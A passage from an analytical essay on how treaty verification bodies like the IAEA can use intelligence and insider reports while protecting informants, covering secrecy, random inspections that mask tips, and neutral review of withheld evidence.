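One official said his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. He still thought the system useful because it kept out nearly everyone else. That may satisfy a government protecting a satellite, since it loses less if only two or three rivals learn the satellite's capabilities. It would not help the engineer if one of those states were her own. The theory is about governments and companies with secrets to share, and she has far more to lose from a single reader than they do.

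Better security at the treaty body may not be enough to persuade governments to share intelligence because, according to Byman (2025), American officials often mark it as closed to all foreigners even when it would not reveal highly sensitive sources or methods. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, nonetheless considers sharing critical because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden work, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to investigate those signs on site.

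### Secrecy and accountability

Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021) observes in its review of the book that people who study international organisations usually consider openness part of good governance. Carnegie and Carson accept that their solution conflicts with this ideal. The solution also gives influence to governments with large intelligence services, because they can share evidence about rivals and withhold it about friends. Even a neutral treaty body would then investigate some countries more than others.

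Hibbs (2012) made a related complaint about the IAEA in *Intel Inside*, writing that specialists had been changing its safeguards system for a decade without explaining the changes to outsiders, including the agency's own members. A government that does not know how analysts weigh intelligence cannot tell whether they are treating it the same as other governments.

Iran had spent years demanding copies of other countries' evidence when it told the IAEA in 2021 that releasing classified information about a country's nuclear material and facilities could harm that country's national security. An accused state can reasonably want both the case against it disclosed and its own lawful secrets kept, but a treaty body will find it hard to do both when the accusation describes one of those secrets.

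A treaty body can publish more about its methods than about its evidence. The IAEA already reports every year on how it uses its inspection resources, which FDD (2017) considers part of the openness the agency owes its members. It could also publish how many outside reports it received, rejected and corroborated. These totals would reveal almost nothing about any one source if the agency received 300 reports in a year, but if it received three, a government that had just faced awkward questions might infer a lot from them. An auditor with access to the files could check the smaller numbers in private, although one more person would then know what the files contain.

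### Hiding one visit among twenty

A visit can expose a source even if nobody leaks anything. Suppose inspectors make 20 visits a year to declared sites, of which four follow reports and 16 are random. A government that knows only these totals should think there is a 20 per cent chance that any given visit followed a report. If five people could equally have been the source, it should think there is a 4 per cent chance that any particular one of them made a report (20 per cent divided by five).

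Suppose inspectors arrive at an unlisted secret site that no random visit could have reached. If a report from one of the five is the only plausible explanation, each faces a 20 per cent suspicion, five times as much as before.

The treaty body could halve the suspicion at declared sites to 2 per cent by making 36 random visits instead of 16, which would double its total number of visits. Removing a detail from its questions, so that ten people could have been the source, would have the same effect and cost much less. More random visits to declared sites would not reduce suspicion at the secret site. That suspicion would fall from 20 to 10 per cent if satellite images and trade records led inspectors to as many undeclared sites as reports did.

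These figures are too reassuring for a guilty government's declared sites, because the government knows which one has something to hide. Suppose it has 100 declared sites, and inspectors make their 16 random visits among them. The guilty site has a 16 per cent chance of a random visit that year. If the government also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has reported the site and caused a visit, it should work out the probability as follows when inspectors appear:

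P(report | visit) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16) ≈ 0.41

Each of the five people then has an estimated 8 per cent chance of being the informant, twice the earlier figure. Random visits still help, but they protect an informant at a site that is violating the treaty less than one would expect from the simple totals.

Even 4 per cent may be too much, because although a court should not convict anyone on such evidence, a security service can question all five people and search their computers, as the NSA did with the six who had printed Winner's document. The random visits also have to look like those prompted by a report. If inspectors take samples from the drains only when they have a report, the government can ignore the 16 random ones.

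### Asking the accused state without pointing to the source

The treaty body eventually has to question the engineer's government. It could ask how the plant has used each of its 12 halls since January, so that the government has to account for the locked hall without learning that anyone mentioned it. The answer may take weeks to prepare and check, and an honest government has to do 12 times the work it would if asked only about the locked hall, without knowing which record would clear it. The answer proves little by itself, but if the government calls the hall a storeroom and inspectors later find uranium particles there, they can show that it gave a false account.

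Delay can protect the engineer because more people learn about the machines. Only nine people saw them arrive in March, but by December all 60 pass holders may have walked past them. Delay also gives the government time to use the machines or move them. It does the most harm when the evidence is easy to remove, as computer chips are. It can also be unfair to an innocent government, whose staff may have forgotten a delivery or thrown away the paperwork.

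If a security service sends a report to see how the treaty body reacts, delaying the reaction is not enough, because the service knows when it sent the report and can wait. The treaty body could make its reaction harder to recognise by sending all its questions to every country in one batch each quarter. Questions about an urgent report would then have to be held for the next batch or sent separately, which would make the reaction easier to recognise.

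A treaty body can also use the report only as a lead and wait until it has other evidence it can show. The Yugoslav tribunal did this with some of its intelligence. In the engineer's case, analysts might find a new cooling unit in a satellite picture of the plant and ask the government about that.

Analysts can do some of this searching in material the agency already holds, without alerting anyone outside. Krawec describes an IAEA database that automatically collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. But all the agency's analysts can use the database, so colleagues would see from a new label for the metals plant that someone was interested in it. Analysts who need new satellite pictures could buy pictures of 30 plants to hide their interest in one, if the budget allows.

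Independent evidence gives the accused government something it can examine and dispute, which makes this the fairest method and the one most likely to produce convincing proof. It is also the slowest, because a hall with an ordinary roof may show nothing from above, and the treaty body could wait years while holding a true report. Analysts who already believe the engineer may also see a cooling unit where there is only a water tank, so a colleague who has not read the summary should also look at the picture.

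A neutral reviewer could examine a document that the treaty body cannot show to the accused government. Both sides would have to accept the reviewer, which might take months. The government could give the reviewer 50 genuine letters from the same ministry and period, and the reviewer could compare their reference numbers, signatures and layout with the disputed page. The government would not see the page, so it would have trouble altering its samples to make the page look false. This might have given Iran a better test of the "alleged studies" papers than looking at them on a screen, without giving its security service a copy to trace to its source.

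The reviewer could still miss a mistake that an insider would notice, such as a form of address that nobody in the ministry used. The government would also have to accept a verdict on evidence it had not seen, and the reviewer would be one more person who could leak that evidence. A government that believes the treaty body works for its enemies may not trust a reviewer whom the treaty body helped to choose.
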